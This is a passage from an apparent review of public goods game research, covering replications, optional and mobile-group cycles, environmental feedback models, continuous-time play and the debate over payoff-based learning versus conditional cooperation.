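The original experiment included only seven groups of twelve, so Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated it with 1,008 people at seven European laboratories, using the same software and instructions. The results met all of their criteria for a successful replication in five places. In the other two they were weaker but pointed the same way:

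| Last round | Chose sanctions | Contribution with sanctions | Contribution without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 2.0 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 2.1 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 1.3 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | 3.4 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 2.4 |
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | 3.0 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 2.2 |

In Oxford and Warsaw, players with sanctions did not earn significantly more than players without them.

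The experiment is better evidence about what keeps cooperation going than about why people cooperate. Because players chose whether to face sanctions, those who stayed in the group without them may have been less cooperative to begin with. Players also saw the average earnings in both groups before each choice. A conditional cooperator would move to the group with sanctions because she expected others there to give more, but a selfish player would also move because people there earned more.

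### Preferences that change during the game

All of Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations assume that a student's table stays the same for ten rounds while her expectations change. Their main evidence for this is that students who filled in the table after playing gave much the same answers as students who filled it in before. Eighteen of the students who had already played ten rounds entered only zeros, compared with 14 of those who hadn't played yet. Chance could easily produce such a small difference, though it is also what one would expect if a few people had given up on cooperating.

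Comparing different people can't show whether any one person changed, but Andreozzi and colleagues describe two studies that followed individuals. Muller and colleagues measured people's contribution tables in each of five rounds, and Volk and colleagues measured them three times over five months. Both found that the overall mix of types was stable, but almost two thirds of the people in the first study and nearly half in the second changed type at least once.

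Andreozzi and colleagues therefore had 134 students in Trento fill in a table in each of ten rounds. They used a simpler game for two Strangers, in which each player could pass 0, 50 or 100 tokens to the other, who received three times that amount. One player moved first. Before learning their roles, students stated how much they would pass as the first player, and how much they would pass as the second player in response to each of the three possible amounts.

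About two thirds of the students began as conditional cooperators, but many didn't stay that way. The researchers called a student's type stable if her first-round choice was also her most frequent choice in the last five rounds. Of those who began as free riders, 77% were stable, compared with 48% of conditional cooperators who didn't match exactly and 30% of perfect matchers. Many perfect matchers ended up passing nothing whatever the other player did, and hardly anyone switched the other way.

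Falling expectations explain part of this. Students who expected others to return a generous transfer were more likely to do so themselves. But after the researchers accounted for expectations, the odds that a student would make conditionally cooperative choices still fell by about a sixth each round. Fischbacher and Gächter's own estimates give weak evidence of a similar decline. When they analysed the two halves of the game separately, contributions followed the less generous tables more closely in the second half. By these estimates, a student with the average table who expected 8 tokens would have given about 6.1 in the first half and 5.6 in the second.

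Andreozzi and colleagues consider three reasons for the drift. Conditional cooperators may stop reciprocating when they find out that others wouldn't reciprocate. To test this, the researchers showed half of the students the other player's full table whenever they moved first. These students changed no faster than the rest, which makes this explanation less likely. Some students may also have cooperated early to encourage others in the room and stopped as the end approached. Or they may have learned that reciprocating loses money, which the researchers think matters more than discovering that others don't reciprocate.

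Players in the two-player Trento game filled in a new table after every result, which may have led them to reconsider more often than they would in an ordinary public goods game. Still, the players who changed the most had begun with the tidiest tables, whereas obvious confusion would have produced random-looking ones. People can evidently submit a table that perfectly matches the others' contributions and soon abandon it, and some researchers suspect that such tables reflect misunderstanding of the game as much as fairness.

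## 1999 to the present: Cycles of joining, contributing and withdrawing

Conditional cooperation with a selfish bias can bring contributions down, but it gives nobody a reason to raise them again. When contributions recovered in the experiments so far, it was usually because the experimenter had announced a restart or let players punish each other. For contributions to rise and fall repeatedly, low contributions must themselves make contributing more attractive. This can happen if players are free to leave, which most public goods experiments don't allow.

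### A game that players can refuse

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, studied what happens when players can stay out. They took the idea from Rousseau's description of a stag hunt, in which each hunter can join the party or go off alone to catch a hare. Their model has a large population of contributors, free riders (whom biologists usually call defectors) and loners, who take a small safe payoff instead of playing. From time to time, chance picks *N* people and offers them a public goods game. The loners refuse, and the other *S* people play. If *k* of the players contribute one unit each, and the pot grows by a multiplier *r*, the payoffs are

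free rider: *rk*/*S*

contributor: *rk*/*S* − 1

loner: *σ*

If only one person wants to play, there is no game, and she also gets *σ*. This safe payoff lies between 0 and *r* − 1, so a loner earns more than someone in a group of free riders but less than someone in a group of contributors. People belong to one of the three types before they know who else will play, and they neither remember nor recognise one another.

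The pot is divided only among those who play, so the MPCR is *r*/*S* and rises when people stay out. With a multiplier of 3, a contributed unit returns this much to its giver:

| Players who join | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the giver | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |

In a group of five, a contributor loses 0.4 units by giving. In a group of three she breaks even, and in a pair she gains half a unit. Players in a pair therefore face no dilemma, because each earns more by giving, whatever the other does.

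Yet within any mixed group, however small, free riders earn one unit more than contributors. Contributors can still do better overall, for example when equal numbers of contributors and free riders meet at random in pairs. Two contributors earn 2 each, and two free riders earn nothing. In a mixed pair, the free rider earns 1.5 and the contributor 0.5. Contributors therefore average 1.25 and free riders 0.75.

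Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) illustrates it with two groups of ten, one with eight contributors and the other with two. The example is a little misleading because its contributors do well by being concentrated in one group. In the model, groups form at random, and contributors do better only when groups are so small that each contributor gets back more than they give.

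The average payoffs show how each type prepares the way for the next. The figures below follow from the formulas of Hauert and colleagues, with up to five players, a multiplier of 3 and a safe payoff of 1:

| Population | Contributors earn | Free riders earn | Loners earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% contributors, 10% each of the others | 1.74 | 2.07 | 1 |
| 80% free riders, 10% each of the others | −0.07 | 0.26 | 1 |
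| 80% loners, 10% each of the others | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1 |

When most people contribute, free riders earn the most, so free riding spreads. Once free riders are common, the pot is nearly empty and those who stay out earn the most. When most people stay out, the few who still play meet in very small groups, where contributing is profitable. Contributors then earn more than those who stay out, which draws people back into the game. The groups grow and free riding becomes profitable again, completing what biologists call a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

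### When the cycle repeats

These payoffs give the direction of change, but the population could still settle at some mixture of the three types. To find out whether it does, we need a rule for how people change type. Hauert and colleagues assume that people occasionally compare their earnings with those of someone chosen at random. If the other person earns more, they copy her with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population, this leads to the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory:

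rate of change of *xᵢ* = *xᵢ* × (*Pᵢ* − *P̄*)

Here *xᵢ* is the share of type *i* in the population, *Pᵢ* is that type's average payoff, and *P̄* is the average payoff across the whole population. Types that earn more than average spread, and those that earn less shrink.

The model becomes easier to follow with two quantities, the share of loners in the population, *z*, and the share of contributors among the people willing to play, *f*. They change according to

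d*f*/d*t* = −*f*(1 − *f*) × *F*(*z*)

d*z*/d*t* = [*σ* − (*r* − 1)*f*] × *z*(1 − *z*)(1 − *z*ᴺ⁻¹)

where *F*(*z*) is the average advantage of free riders over contributors:

*F*(*z*) = 1 + (*r* − 1)*z*ᴺ⁻¹ − (*r*/*N*) × (1 − *z*ᴺ)/(1 − *z*)

This advantage depends on the share of loners, not on the ratio of contributors to free riders. With *N* = 5 and *r* = 3, it is positive when fewer than about 46% of people are loners and negative when more are. In the second equation, loners increase whenever *f* is below *σ*/(*r* − 1), which is one half in this example.

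Contributors gain on free riders only when loners are common, and loners decline only when contributors are common among the players. When the share of loners passes 46%, contributors begin to gain on free riders but are still scarce, so loners keep increasing for a while. By the time contributors make up half of the players, loners are well above 46%, so contributors continue to gain and the population keeps overshooting its equilibrium.

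Whether there is a lasting cycle depends on the multiplier, *r*. When almost everyone is a loner, nearly all games are between two people, and a contributed unit returns *r*/2 to its giver. If *r* is 2 or less, contributing never beats free riding, and the population returns to staying out after at most a brief burst of cooperation. If *r* is above 2 but below *N*, the population repeatedly follows the same closed loop of mixtures. Hauert and colleagues prove this by finding a quantity that stays constant along the path. In this example, the only mixture at which the population could rest is 46% loners, 27% contributors and 27% free riders.

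The swings along a closed loop neither grow nor shrink, and their size depends only on where the population started. Hauert and colleagues admit that this result is unusual and mathematically delicate. In their second paper, they tried other rules for how people learn. If people always copy a randomly chosen person who earns more, simulated populations of 5,000 keep oscillating. If people instead switch to whatever currently pays best, the swings die out and the three types settle into a stable mixture. The option to stay out keeps contributors from disappearing under all of these rules, but whether the oscillation lasts depends on how people learn.

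The same paper also places players on a grid, where they play with their neighbours and copy them. If players can stay out for a safe payoff of 1, contributors survive at any multiplier above 2, compared with about 3.9 when nobody can stay out. At low multipliers, the three types follow one another across the grid in waves, and at high multipliers the loners die out.

In later models too, the cycle is only one possible outcome. *Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups* (2024) finds specific values of the multiplier that trigger it. *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen, 2025) models imitation at the group level and finds both steady states and several kinds of cycle.

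Two predictions of the original model are surprising. First, each type earns *σ* on average over a full loop, so people do no better than if the public good had never existed. The 2002 paper's title refers to this, since Lewis Carroll's Red Queen has to run to stay where she is. Second, a larger multiplier reduces the average share of contributors among the players, which is *σ*/(*r* − 1). With a safe payoff of 1, this share falls from a half to a third as the multiplier rises from 3 to 4, because fewer contributors are then enough to make the game as attractive as staying out. In ordinary public goods experiments, by contrast, people give more when the return is higher.

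### Fifty rounds with a way out

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003) tested the model with 280 first-semester biology students in Bonn, Hamburg and Kiel, in twenty groups of 14. Each group played 57 rounds without knowing how many there would be. In every round, a computer picked six of the 14 at random, and each of the six could take a guaranteed €1.25 or join the game. Those who joined then gave either €1.25 or nothing, before they knew how many others had joined. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 3.6, so each euro returned 60 cents to its giver when six players joined, 90 cents when four joined and €1.20 when three joined.

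In the first seven rounds, the students saw false results. Eight of the groups saw mostly contributors (61% of choices on average), six saw mostly free riders (64%) and six saw mostly loners (79%). In round eight, the most common real choice matched the model in all three cases. Students tended to free ride after seeing contributors, stay out after seeing free riders and contribute after seeing loners.

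Because the experimenters controlled what the students saw, this is good evidence that each situation leads to the next. It is less clear that students copied successful people, as they do in the model. In a round with four loners, one contributor and one free rider, the free rider would earn €2.25 and the contributor €1.00, so a student who copied the highest earner would join without contributing. The students who contributed may have worked out that giving pays in a small group, or they may have wanted to get a game going.

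The next 50 rounds, with true results, show whether a cycle ran by itself. Averaged over all the groups, it is invisible:

| | Loners | Contributors | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 21–35 | 32.2% | 30.1% | 37.7% |
| Rounds 36–50 | 32.4% | 29.1% | 38.6% |

Since averaging can hide cycles, the researchers recorded each change in a group's most common choice from one round to the next. They counted changes in the predicted order (contributing to free riding, free riding to staying out, staying out to contributing) and in the reverse order. Predicted changes were significantly more frequent than reverse ones in a test that treated each of the twenty groups as one observation.

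This is a strong test because it distinguishes a cycle, which repeats its changes in one order, from random choice. If students had chosen at random, with the same probabilities in every round, the most common choice would still have changed often, but it would have gone from contributing to free riding as often as from free riding to contributing. A single decline can't explain the result either, because it would add only one or two changes in the predicted order over 50 rounds.

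Semmann and colleagues also aligned the groups at the round in which each first reached its highest share of loners, and averaged the rounds that followed. Contributors became most common next, followed by free riders and then loners again. Aligning the groups makes the cycle easier to see but gives weaker evidence, because the share of loners would fall after its highest point even without a cycle. Only the order in which the other two choices rise is informative. The groups drifted out of step within ten rounds, so the cycle had no fixed length.

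The average levels were close to the predictions. The model implied that players would choose to stay out at least 42% of the time, but they did so 33% of the time. Of those who joined, 43% contributed, compared with a predicted 38%.

Contributions did not decay on average, which is remarkable for such a long game, but the cycle may not be the only reason. With two thirds of students joining, a contributor could expect to get back about 88% of what she gave, so giving €1.25 cost her roughly 15 cents. Average earnings were consistent with this, at €1.46 for free riders and €1.32 for contributors. Isaac, Walker and Thomas had already found that contributions hardly fell in a compulsory game when a token returned 0.75 to its giver. Semmann and colleagues had no compulsory game for comparison, so their experiment can't show whether people kept contributing because of the swings or because giving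 cost so little.

### Contributors who move away

Players can also withdraw from one group by joining another. In *Mobility and Cooperation*, Ehrhart and Keser (1999) had 90 students in Karlsruhe play for 30 rounds in ten separate populations of nine. Each population began as three groups of three. Before each later round, a player could stay, move to another group or start a new one. Either move cost 5 units of laboratory money. Players saw the size and average contribution of every group in all earlier rounds.

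Each player had 10 tokens a round, and the value of a contributed token depended on the size of the group:

| Group size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to each member (MPCR) | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Return to the whole group | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

All nine players would earn the most by forming one group and giving everything, but contributors had a reason to avoid free riders. Suppose four players each give all 10 tokens and earn 22 units. A free rider then joins them from a group where nobody gives. She earns 30 units, or 25 after paying for the move, compared with 10 in her old group. The return on each token falls from 0.55 to 0.5, so the four contributors now earn 20 units each instead of 22.

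Players changed groups often, with an average of 41 moves in each population. Groups with high contributions attracted new members. Contributions then fell and members left, some of them to found new groups. Players who gave more over the whole game didn't move more often than the others, but they tended to leave larger groups and join smaller ones. Ehrhart and Keser describe the more cooperative players as being "on the run" from the less cooperative ones, who kept following them.

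Players founded 32 new groups, and in 21 of them the founder put all 10 tokens into the public account while she was the group's only member. This lost her 3 units, on top of the cost of moving, and benefited nobody else. The most plausible explanation is Ehrhart and Keser's, that she was advertising her willingness to cooperate.

The evidence for a cycle is less direct than in the volunteering experiment. Ehrhart and Keser tested each step separately and didn't count how often a population went through all of them in order. Contributions fell even in groups whose size hadn't changed, so newcomers can't be the only cause of the decline. Where a group did grow, its members might have given less because each token returned less. In groups that shrank, contributions recovered only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. Contributions revived mainly in other groups. The average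 over all players was 5.17 tokens and drifted slightly downwards.

When people can move between groups, contributors don't always keep fleeing free riders. When Gürerk and colleagues let people choose between a group with sanctions and one without, nearly everyone ended up in the group with sanctions. Contributors there could make free riding unprofitable, so they didn't need to leave to escape it.

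### A resource that wears out and recovers

In the optional game, free riding eventually shrinks the groups, which makes contributing worthwhile. Damage to the environment can do the same. In a commons such as a pasture that anyone may graze, a farmer gains little by holding back when grass is plentiful. If overgrazing ruins the pasture, restoring it may become worth the effort.

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, added such a resource to the replicator equation. Its state, *n*, runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (plentiful), and *x* is the share of people who cooperate. People meet in pairs. When the resource is plentiful, they play a prisoner's dilemma, so defecting always earns more. When it is depleted, cooperating always earns more. In between, each payoff is a weighted average of its values in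 these two states. The general equations are

*ε* × d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*) × (payoff of cooperators − payoff of defectors)

d*n*/d*t* = *n*(1 − *n*) × [*θx* − (1 − *x*)]

The number *θ* states how fast cooperators restore the resource relative to how fast defectors degrade it, and a small *ε* means that behaviour changes quickly compared with the resource. In their first example, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors 1 each when the resource is plentiful. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves her with nothing. When the resource is depleted, cooperators and defectors swap payoffs. With *θ* = 2, the equations become

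*ε* × d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*)(1 − 2*n*)

d*n*/d*t* = *n*(1 − *n*)(3*x* − 1)

Cooperation therefore rises when the resource is below half of its maximum, and the resource recovers when more than a third of people cooperate. This gives four possible situations:

| | Resource below half | Resource above half |
|---|---|---|
| **More than a third cooperate** | Cooperation and the resource both rise | Cooperation falls while the resource still rises |
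| **Fewer than a third cooperate** | Cooperation rises while the resource still falls | Cooperation and the resource both fall |

The population starts at the top left, then moves to the top right, the bottom right, the bottom left and back to the top left. In this example it follows a closed loop, as in the optional game with a multiplier above 2.

The closed loop depends on the exact symmetry between the two sets of payoffs. For other payoffs, Weitz and colleagues derived a condition that compares how much the better choice gains in each state. When the resource is plentiful, let defecting earn *d*₁ more than cooperating against a defector, and *c*₁ more against a cooperator. When the resource is depleted, let cooperating earn *d*₀ more than defecting against a defector, and *c*₀ more against a cooperator. The swings grow if

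*d*₁/*c*₁ > *d*₀/*c*₀

and die out if the left side is smaller. In one of their examples the two ratios are 0.5 and 0.17, and the population swings ever closer to the extremes. In another they are 0.33 and 0.63, and it settles at an intermediate state. Rewarding people who cooperate while others still defect in a depleted environment raises *d*₀, so it can stop the swings.

Growing swings would be hard to recognise in practice. The population spends longer and longer near each extreme, so someone who watched it for a limited time might see only what looks like a stable state or a single collapse.

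In this model, how fast the resource changes affects the timing of the swings but not whether they last. In *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, however, Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) found that in a broader family of models the outcome also depends on how fast the environment changes relative to behaviour. In *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), where each place has its own resource, the swings settle into a steady state if resources change fast enough.

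None of this can explain swings in an ordinary public goods experiment, where a token is worth the same in every round however little people gave before. It may apply to vaccination, an example Weitz and colleagues mention. When few people are ill, parents have less reason to vaccinate their children. If enough decline, an outbreak gives the others a reason to vaccinate again. The model proves that such feedback could produce cycles, but it isn't evidence that it has. A more recent modelling paper, *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (2025), still lists experiments with people as future work.

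### Playing without rounds

Fixed rounds might hide or create swings in contributions, because players can respond to one another only at set times. Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2014), in *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment*, compared fixed rounds with continuous play. Students at Santa Cruz played for ten minutes in groups of four, with 25 tokens and an MPCR of 0.3. In some groups, players set their contributions with a slider that they could move at any time. The computer showed everyone's current contribution almost at once and paid players continuously. Players in the other groups made ten decisions, one a minute. Some groups of each kind could also exchange written messages.

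An earlier experiment by Friedman and Oprea gave reason to expect that continuous play would help. Pairs playing a prisoner's dilemma in continuous time cooperated 81% to 93% of the time. A player could try cooperating for a moment at almost no cost, and could respond to a defection before the other player gained much from it. Players used brief changes, or pulses, to signal what they wanted.

In groups of four without messages, continuous time helped only a little. Players contributed an average of 29% of their tokens, compared with 17% in groups that decided once a minute, a difference that was not clearly significant. Contributions decayed in both cases.

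But individual players' contributions rose and fell a lot while the average decayed. Oprea and colleagues measured this movement as total variation, the sum of the sizes of all changes in a player's contribution. In continuous time without messages, the four members of a group together moved their sliders by between 851 and 6,190 tokens. The mean was about 3,200, equivalent to each player going from nothing to full contribution and back 16 times in ten minutes. With messages, the mean fell to about 830, and players gave 75% of their tokens.

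The researchers interpret this volatility as failed coordination. If one of two players briefly raises her contribution, the other knows to respond. In a group of four, each of the other three can wait for somebody else to do so. This explanation fits the finding that contributions were steadier when players could send messages. The experiment shows that contributions in continuous time are volatile, but it gives no evidence that they oscillate, because its measure of total movement would be the same for a regular cycle as for equally large changes at random times.

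One group did arrange an oscillation on purpose. After about two and a half minutes, its members agreed by message that one person at a time could stop contributing while the others gave everything. The scheme worked for a while, until they tried to replace it with an agreement to give half, which three of them kept only briefly. Taking turns would have earned each player an average of 28.75 points over a full rotation, compared with 30 if everyone had always given everything and 25 if nobody had given anything. (The researchers couldn't see why players would choose such a complicated scheme.)

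### Swings in individual contributions

Individual players' contributions can swing even when their groups' contributions don't. Palfrey and Prisbrey's list of puzzles from earlier experiments included individuals who alternated "between extreme generosity and extreme selfishness". They took this puzzle from Ledyard's survey and found few such oddities in their own data. In their experiment, they drew a new value for each player's private tokens in every round, so a perfectly selfish player would give everything in some rounds and nothing in others while following the same rule throughout. We can therefore attribute a swing to a player's changing attitude only if we know that her payoffs stayed the same.

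Frequent reversals in a player's contributions are not evidence of oscillation, even when payoffs are constant. If the contributions were unrelated random numbers, each round between the first and the last would have a two-thirds chance of being a peak or a trough, so a ten-round game would contain more than five on average.

The usual measures of spread don't help either, as Oprea and colleagues point out. A player who gives 24 tokens for five rounds and then nothing for five has the same variance as one who alternates between 24 and nothing each round. Total variation distinguishes them, giving 24 tokens for the first and 216 for the second, but it can't distinguish a regular cycle from large random changes.

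An oscillation differs from random variation in that its past helps to predict whether it will next rise or fall. To test for this, researchers can shuffle a player's rounds many times and compare the results with the real order. Shuffling preserves the average and spread of her contributions but destroys any pattern in time. If the real sequence is no more regular than the shuffled ones, there is no reason to call it a cycle. Researchers must first remove any general decline, since that is also a pattern in time. The sequence must also be long enough for a cycle to repeat. In ten rounds, a five-round cycle would occur only twice, which would be hard to tell from chance.

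A regular pattern in contributions does not establish its cause. If free riders drive contributors away, free riding should increase before people leave, and people should leave before contributions recover. Semmann and colleagues could test their explanation because it predicted the order of three different choices. Data on contributions alone, whether from people, learning algorithms or language models, seldom allow such a test.

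Hausladen and colleagues made the largest recent attempt to sort individual paths, but their results don't show how many people oscillate. The Switchers they identified, about a fifth of all participants, changed intention nearly half of the time, which is close to the rate expected from random choice. People who strictly alternated would have changed every round, and people who followed longer regular waves would have changed less often than the Switchers did. But a mixture of fast and slow oscillators could produce the same rate as random choice. Finding out how many Switchers follow a cycle would require testing the order of their choices, preferably in games much longer than ten rounds.

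## 2010 to 2024: The dispute over confusion and learning

When players can't leave a public goods game, contributions usually just fall. Conditional cooperation became a leading explanation for this, but since the early 2010s Maxwell Burton-Chellew, the biologist Stuart West and their colleagues have argued for another. They think most players simply want money but misjudge at first which choice earns the most. Players then repeat choices that earned them more and drop those that earned less, which the researchers call payoff-based learning.

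Ordinary experiments can't easily distinguish the two explanations, because players usually see both what the others gave and what they themselves earned. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and the MPCR is 0.4. One gives 10 tokens and the others give 5 each, so she ends the round with 20. She may resent having given twice as much as the others, or she may notice that giving 10 tokens left her no better off than when she started. Either way, she will probably give less next time. If the others had given 15 each, she would have earned 32 tokens and had neither reason to give less.

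### Hiding the game from its players

To find out what payoff-based learning would do on its own, Burton-Chellew and West invited people to put virtual coins into a "black box" that would return an uncertain number of coins. The box was really a public goods game with other people in the room, but players saw only what they put in and what they got back. Because players didn't know they had groupmates, they couldn't be fair or resentful towards them.

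*The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) summarises the first of these experiments. Players contributed 40% to 50% of their coins at the start and about 15% in the sixteenth and last round. Contributions followed much the same path in an ordinary version of the game, where players could see their groupmates' decisions. In the last round of both versions, most players gave nothing and about 4% gave everything.

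Payoff-based learning is therefore enough to produce the typical decay in contributions. This doesn't prove that it causes the decay in ordinary games, where players have read how the payoffs work. But if those players understood the game perfectly, the close match between the two contribution paths would have to be a coincidence.

In *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) also compared an ordinary game with one that gave players little information, but found instead that simple learning could not produce the changes in contributions that economists usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

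Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, analysed individual choices and found that a rule for increasing one's own income explained them best. Players who saw their groupmates' contributions responded to them somewhat, but not if they also saw their groupmates' earnings. Anyone who understood the game could have calculated those earnings from the contributions, so seeing them should have made no difference.

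### When earnings are hard to read

Payoff-based learning should work better in some games than in others. A player's earnings depend on her own contribution and on everybody else's, and if the others' contributions matter much more, she will find it hard to notice what her own cost her. Burton-Chellew and West measure her influence over her earnings as

influence = (1 − *m*) / [(1 − *m*) + *m*(*n* − 1)]

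where *m* is the MPCR and *n* the group size. The numerator is what she loses by giving her whole endowment, taken as 1. The other term, *m*(*n* − 1), is what she gains if all the others give everything instead of nothing.

They tested this measure with 216 people in Oxford, who played for 16 rounds with black boxes of three kinds:

| Group size | MPCR | Influence | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
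| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | Fell from 46% to 15% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | Ended at just over 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | Ended at just over 50% |

Players with little influence had apparently learned nothing by round 16. Burton-Chellew and West later ran these two harder versions for 40 rounds, secretly replacing the other players with computers. Final contributions were 27% in the groups of twelve and 31% in the groups of three, so people do learn under these conditions, but slowly.

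Influence also predicted how fast contributions fell in the 237 published games that Burton-Chellew and West collected. Contributions fell faster in small groups and at low returns, where players have more influence. Burton-Chellew and West tried models in which players care about fairness or about preserving valuable public goods, but none fitted as well. However, the models assumed that the mix of free riders and conditional cooperators doesn't depend on group size or the return.

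Isaac and colleagues had suggested a rival explanation that fits this pattern equally well. In their account, people keep giving when they can hope to end up better off than if nobody gave. If *A* is the number of tokens that each groupmate must give for a player to break even on one token of her own, then influence equals *A*/(1 + *A*), so the two measures rank all games in the same order. We therefore can't tell, by comparing games of different sizes and returns, whether contributions last longer because players fail to notice the cost or because they have better prospects of gaining from cooperation.

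Two further results favour learning. Influence mattered less in games where players also saw their groupmates' earnings, and so could see that those who gave less earned more. Burton-Chellew and West also examined ten games with an MPCR above 1, in which giving everything is best for both the giver and the group. The 255 players in these games should have given everything from the start, whether selfish or kind, but they began by giving 66% on average. Contributions then rose faster in the games where players had more influence.

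### Separating earnings from other people's choices

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, kept the ordinary game and changed only what players saw after each round. Their 616 participants, mostly students in Lausanne, played nine rounds as Partners in groups of four, with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. Some groups saw only their own earnings, some saw only what their groupmates had given, some saw both, and some saw nothing. (Those who saw contributions saw each member's in the first year of the study and only the group's average in the second, which made no significant difference.)

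| What players saw | Number of groups | Change per round, in percentage points | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | −1.0 | 24% |
| Contributions | 53 | −1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | −3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | −3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among players who saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only contributions. When players who saw contributions were also told their earnings, contributions fell 1.5 percentage points a round faster. The added information should have made no difference to players who understood the payoffs, because they could have worked out their earnings from the contributions.

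Players can also work out what their groupmates gave from their own earnings. Someone who gave 10 tokens and earned 21.2 can calculate that the other three gave 18 between them. Players who saw only their earnings may therefore have been reacting to their groupmates. If so, players who saw the contributions directly should have reacted at least as strongly, but they did not.

This is probably the best evidence that payoff-based learning matters in an ordinary public goods game, but it is weaker evidence against conditional cooperation. Contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster among players who saw contributions than among players who saw nothing. Burton-Chellew and Guérin call this effect negligible because it wasn't statistically significant. But the condition without information had only 21 groups, so the confidence interval is wide, running from a decline 2.2 points a round faster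 to one about half a point slower. The true effect could be as large as the measured effect of seeing earnings.

How much of the decline is attributed to each of the two causes also depends on which information is added first. Compared with showing players nothing, showing them contributions steepens the decline by 0.9 points a round, and showing them earnings as well steepens it by another 1.5. Showing them earnings alone steepens it by 2.6 points a round, and adding contributions steepens it no further.

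*Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation* (Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea, 2017) also found that information about their own payoffs made people less cooperative in the long run, although they played a competitive game.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin also had each participant play one round with three computers before the main game and another afterwards. Participants knew that the computers contributed at random and that giving could benefit nobody, yet 82% gave something in the first round, and the average contribution was 41% of their tokens. In the second round, the averages were between 27% and 35%, depending on what players had seen in the main game. Contributions fell most among those who had seen their earnings, so they must have learned something about the payoffs and not only about their groupmates.

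But they can't simply have learned that giving loses money. Players who had seen only their earnings gave 18% of their tokens in their last round with people, whereas the average with computers immediately afterwards was at least 27% in every condition. Perhaps they gave more because computers that choose at random give half of their tokens on average, more than people were giving by then. Or they may have treated the new task as a fresh start.

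At the end, the researchers asked 568 of the participants what had motivated them when they played with people. Of these, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible, and 6% had wanted to earn more than the others. Another 28% said they had cared most about equal outcomes, and 12% about the group's earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin stress the selfish majority, but the remaining 40% is a large minority. Participants answered after cooperation had largely failed, which may have affected their memory of why they contributed.

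### Matching the contributions of computers

Fischbacher and colleagues' contribution tables had seemed to show directly that people want to match what others give. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) gave people the same task with computers as groupmates. The participants fell into the same types as people who play with other people, including conditional cooperators. Those who misunderstood how to earn the most gave more, and the usual control questions did not guarantee that participants understood.

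This experiment had only 72 participants and a similar earlier one only 40, and neither had the same people fill in a table for both kinds of groupmate. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a much larger test in Lausanne, in which 845 people did both:

| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
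| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Only 7% of the participants gave conditionally to people and nothing to computers, as one would expect of people who understand the game and care about fairness. Another 9% gave nothing to either, and 65% were conditional cooperators with both. The researchers also filled in some of the tables with zeros in advance, so participants could free ride without effort. Of the 64 people who received these tables, 70% changed them to give something to the computers.

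People may also give to computers out of habits of fairness learned elsewhere, or because they don't believe that their groupmates are computers. The researchers reply that both explanations would undermine experiments with people too. If habit governs what people do in a laboratory, a one-shot game with strangers doesn't reveal what they want either, and participants who distrust the instructions may equally doubt that their human groupmates exist.

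Players may also treat a computer like a person. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, people playing a prisoner's dilemma cooperated about as often with a computer as with a person, but less often with a roulette wheel. Those participants knew nothing about how the computer made its choices, whereas the people in Lausanne knew that theirs chose at random, which made it more like the roulette wheel. The objection that players may treat computers like people doesn't apply to the black box, since its players didn't think they had any groupmates.

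### The restart effect with computers

The restart effect is evidence against learning about payoffs being the only cause of decay. Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, reproduced the effect. Contributions no longer jumped after the restart when groupmates couldn't see them, but they did when players knew their groupmates were computers programmed to reproduce human decisions.

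Burton-Chellew takes the first result to mean that players give more after a restart to influence the others. This reading fits the weak or missing restart effect among Strangers. But a conditional cooperator might also give less when contributions are invisible, if she expects the others to do the same.

Burton-Chellew attributes the jump in contributions among people playing with computers to mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. For example, a player might think that she earns the most by giving when others give, and expect them to give more at the start of a new game. Concern for the groupmates' welfare can't explain the jump, and neither can a sensible attempt to influence them if the computers only repeat what people did earlier.

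On this reading, however, payoff-based learning alone does not explain restarts. A player who had learned from her earnings that giving costs money would have no reason to start giving again. To give again, she must still believe that giving can pay under the right conditions, and change her mind about whether those conditions hold. She would then behave much like a conditional cooperator, but for selfish reasons.

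### Two questions about the same game

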